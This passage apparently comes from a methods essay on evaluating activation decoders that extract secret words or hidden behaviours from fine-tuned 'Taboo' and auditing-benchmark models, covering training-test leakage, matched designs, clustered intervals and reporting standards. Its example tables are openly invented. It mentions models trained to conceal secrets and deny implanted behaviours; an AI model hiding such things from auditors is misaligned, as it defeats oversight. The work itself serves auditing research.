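A better approach is to keep the test cases the same and change the decoder's training. Suppose an evaluator has twenty secret words and fine-tunes two Taboo models for each, one for training decoders and one for testing them, using separately written hints. The evaluator randomly splits the words into two groups of ten, A and B, and trains two decoders on the same general data. The first decoder is also trained on questions about the secrets of the group A training models, and the second on the same number of questions about the group B training models.

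Both decoders then take the same test on all twenty test models. Every word is familiar to one decoder and new to the other, while the test models are new to both. These scores are invented:

| | Tested on A words | Tested on B words |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained on A words | 62% | 34% |
| Decoder trained on B words | 48% | 44% |

An evaluator who tested only the first decoder would report a drop of 28 points, from 62% to 34%, while one who tested only the second would report a score 4 points higher on new words than on familiar ones. Both comparisons are misleading because the A words are easier.

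Comparing the decoders on the same words avoids this problem. Familiarity adds 14 points on the A words ($62 - 48$) and 10 on the B words ($44 - 34$), or 12 on average. The average also cancels any difference in quality between the decoders, because a better first decoder would raise the 14 and lower the 10 by the same amount. The other 16 points of the first decoder's drop occur because the B words are harder.

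Guessing might account for about half of the 12 points, according to the guess-rate formula. The decoders average 41% on new words. A decoder that reads 41% of cases and guesses the rest from ten memorised words would score about 47%, a gain of 6 points. The other 6 would need another explanation, such as better recognition of familiar words, or partial information that is enough to pick one word from a short list.

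Singh (2026) used this design in *LeakScale* to study benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers get into a language model's training data. Each programming task had four options, and only a private lookup table determined which was right, so a model that had not trained on the task's table entry could only guess. Singh trained pairs of adapters on opposite halves of the table and scored both on every task. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two language models and two programming languages.

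The same method can be applied to decoders, but those gains don't show how much leakage would add to a decoder's score. A decoder can read some answers that it never trained on, and Singh applied the adapters at a scale of only 0.28 to 0.44.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a study of contamination during pretraining, reports that the effect of leaked answers grew with the number of repetitions and could fade as training continued. The two decoders should therefore get the same number of questions about each familiar word, mixed in at the same stages of training. Adding all these questions at the end would probably make the effect look larger.

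It also helps to train a third decoder on secret words that are not in the test at all. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show why. They continued training a small language model on text containing leaked benchmark questions, and paired each run with a clean run on the same background text. They did this with five random seeds, then calculated

$$D = (\text{leaked} - \text{held-out})_{\text{contaminated run}} - (\text{leaked} - \text{held-out})_{\text{clean run}}.$$

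Each bracket gives the gap between the model's results on the leaked items and on other items from the same benchmark. Comparison with the clean runs showed that the apparent effect of leaking only the answers was baseline drift.

No published study appears to have used a matched design to measure the effect of labelled overlap in activation decoders. The closest is Bersia and Gaintseva's comparison of same-secret and other-secret oracles, which differ only in the source of their training activations. But it tests unlabelled overlap, which lowered the score, so it doesn't measure how much a decoder gains from training on the test answers.

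### Separating concept overlap from template overlap

Two more decoders are enough to measure both kinds of overlap. The evaluator also divides the target prompts into two groups, keeping each prompt family together, and trains one decoder on each combination of word group and prompt group, using the same amount of data for all four. For any test case, one decoder has trained on both the word and the prompt family, one on only the word, one on only the family and one on neither.

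Here are invented averages over all the test cases:

| | New prompt family | Familiar prompt family |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 40% | 44% |
| Familiar word | 48% | 60% |

A familiar word alone adds 8 points and a familiar prompt family alone adds 4, but together they add 20. The 8 points beyond the sum of the separate gains are called an interaction. One possible cause is that the decoder recognises a word best on the kinds of prompt where it learned that word.

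Because of the interaction, drops from separate studies can't be added. Holding out only the word lowers a score of 60% by 16 points, and holding out only the prompt family lowers it by 12. The sum is 28 points, but holding out both lowers the score by only 20, because the sum counts the interaction twice.

Testing a single decoder on old and new wording can miss leakage, so it doesn't replace this design. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit that checks for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on original test questions and on paraphrases. After correction for the clean base model, the gap was 0.187 for models trained on the original questions, but −0.091 for models trained on the paraphrases. The audit did not detect that the second group had also memorised test material. A decoder that has memorised "moon" as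 an answer might likewise do equally well on old and new prompts.

Much of the gain from exposure may also remain when the tasks are reworded. When Singh paraphrased them, exposure still added 3.2 to 10.3 points. When the tasks had a different structure but the same answer, the gain fell by about half or more in two of the four combinations of model and programming language, and stayed about the same in the other two.

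*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls this general approach causal contamination analysis and notes that it takes a lot of compute, because it requires training models specifically for the comparison. Decoders require less compute. Training one oracle for Qwen3-8B takes about 10 GPU-hours, so four decoders with three random seeds each would take about 120, plus the compute needed to make the Taboo models.

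### Counting independent cases

An evaluator can easily collect a thousand answers from a few target models, but answers from the same model tend to be right or wrong together. If there are $k$ models with $n$ prompts each, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{kn},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the spread of true accuracy between models and $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the spread of results within a model. More prompts reduce only the second term.

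The second term is almost zero for Blasi Núñez and colleagues' all-or-nothing validation results at positions before the user's message. With seven models and two training runs, one model changing its result in one run moves the average by $100/14$, or about 7 points. A 7-point difference between two checkpoints could therefore come from a single model. The 14 results also aren't fully independent, since both runs use the same seven words.

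A cluster bootstrap gives an interval that accounts for this. A cluster is a group of related results, such as all the answers about one secret word. The example below uses the matched design's gains on seven words, again with invented numbers: 30, 22, 15, 12, 8, 0 and −3 points.

1. Average all the prompts, questions and repeated answers for each word, so that each word has one gain. The average of the seven gains is 12 points.
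2. Draw seven words at random with replacement. Some words will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average the gains of the words drawn, counting a word twice if it was drawn twice.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

The interval for these gains is about 4 to 20 points. The next table compares it with the interval for 100 words whose gains have the same average and spread. The table also includes an ordinary accuracy score, where the decoder names each model's secret either every time or never, with 3 successes out of 7 or 43 out of 100.

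| Invented result | Interval with 7 models | Interval with 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 43%, all or nothing for each model | 14% to 86% | 33% to 53% |
| Average gain of 12 points in a matched design | 4 to 20 points | 10 to 14 points |

Treating 980 answers from the seven models as independent would shrink the accuracy interval to 40–46%, which is far too narrow for a claim about new models.

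The matched design also helps here, because a word that is hard for both decoders doesn't add to the spread of the gains. But the bootstrap interval is too narrow with so few clusters. A t-interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a spread from seven numbers, would run from about 1 to 23 points instead of 4 to 20. With 100 words, the two intervals are nearly the same.

The right way to cluster the results depends on the claim. Shenoy and colleagues ran 896 investigations, 16 on each of the 56 AuditBench models. But the models cover only 14 behaviours, each implanted in four ways, so a claim about new behaviours rests on 14 clusters. Karvonen and colleagues asked three questions about each of 250 texts from each held-out classification dataset. For a claim about new texts of the same kind, the 750 questions from each dataset form 250 clusters. For a claim about new tasks,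 there are at most seven clusters, one for each dataset.

Bootstrapping over words also treats the trained decoders as fixed. Singh resampled the tasks but trained every adapter with the same seed, and states that the intervals don't cover variation between training runs. Shenoy and colleagues compared eight adapters trained on different sets of categories and attributed a significant part of the differences to ordinary variation between single runs. An evaluator should repeat the whole matched comparison with several seeds, as Shihab and colleagues did with five, and report each result. With only two seeds, reporting both numbers is more honest than calculating an interval from them.

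### Published gaps

The table compares scores with more and less overlap. In the last two rows, the overlap is unlabelled and the score is lower when there is more overlap.

| Study | What differed | More overlap | Less overlap | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenoy and colleagues | Categories of behaviour | 64.4% | About 10% | Test models made by other methods and trained to deny the behaviour |
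| Goel and colleagues | Task, tested on news headlines | 4.22 out of 5 | 1.25 out of 5 | Number of training models, form of the answer |
| Goel and colleagues | Trigger in the test models | 4.76 out of 5 | 4.58 to 4.66 out of 5 | Test models revealed their topics more often |
| Blasi Núñez and colleagues, oracle | Classification task | 80% to 99% | 84.1% to 92.5% | Different datasets |
| Blasi Núñez and colleagues, autoencoder | Words used to choose the checkpoint | 38.4% | 35.8% | Different words, already harder before training |
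| Li and colleagues, model features | Near-duplicates in training | 76.2 out of 100 | About 54 out of 100 | Over 99% less training data |
| Li and colleagues, invented people | Whether facts suit the person's name | 33% | 3.5% | Target model trained on different facts |
| Bersia and Gaintseva | Test word hidden in the training activations | 35% | 71% | Only the source of the training activations |
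| Shenoy and colleagues | Behaviour already present during adapter training | 8% to 10% | 22% to 26% | Different adapters, and different models to train them on |

None of these rows measures labelled concept overlap on a fixed set of test cases. The row on invented people is also a different kind of comparison, because its overlap is with what the decoder knew before it trained on activations. The table omits Bersia and Gaintseva's probes, which scored above 98% on familiar models, because they have no score from folds that keep each model's examples together.

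Goel and colleagues came closest to a matched design for tasks by training two adapters, one per task, and testing each on both. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter trained on the task scored 3.54 points higher than the other on hidden topics ($4.76 - 1.22$) and 2.97 points higher on news ($4.22 - 1.25$), an average of about 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Differences in task difficulty can't explain these gaps, since each comparison uses the same test. The news adapter's larger training set can't explain them either, since the hidden-topic adapter also scored much higher on its own task. Of the large drops in the table, this one can most confidently be attributed to unfamiliarity.

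The table can't provide a standard correction for leakage because the effect ranges from large gains to large losses, and most rows combine it with something else. An evaluator who needs a correction for a particular decoder has to run the matched comparison on that decoder.

### What a report must state

- Which test concepts, target models, tasks and templates appeared in the decoder's training. For each test concept, the report should state whether it was ever a correct answer, how many times, and whether it was present in the training activations.
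- Which models supplied the decoder's starting weights and its training activations.
- The number of distinct held-out words, models or behaviours, with a score for each and an interval that resamples them as whole clusters.
- The number of training runs and the result of each.
- The control scores, with the same grading rule and number of tries as the main score.
- The layer, token positions and decoder questions, along with the alternatives tried and the data used to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues raised accuracy on the user-gender test from 97.0% to 99.5% just by using the last ten tokens instead of the whole prompt.
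- What else changed between the loose and strict tests, if the report gives a drop.
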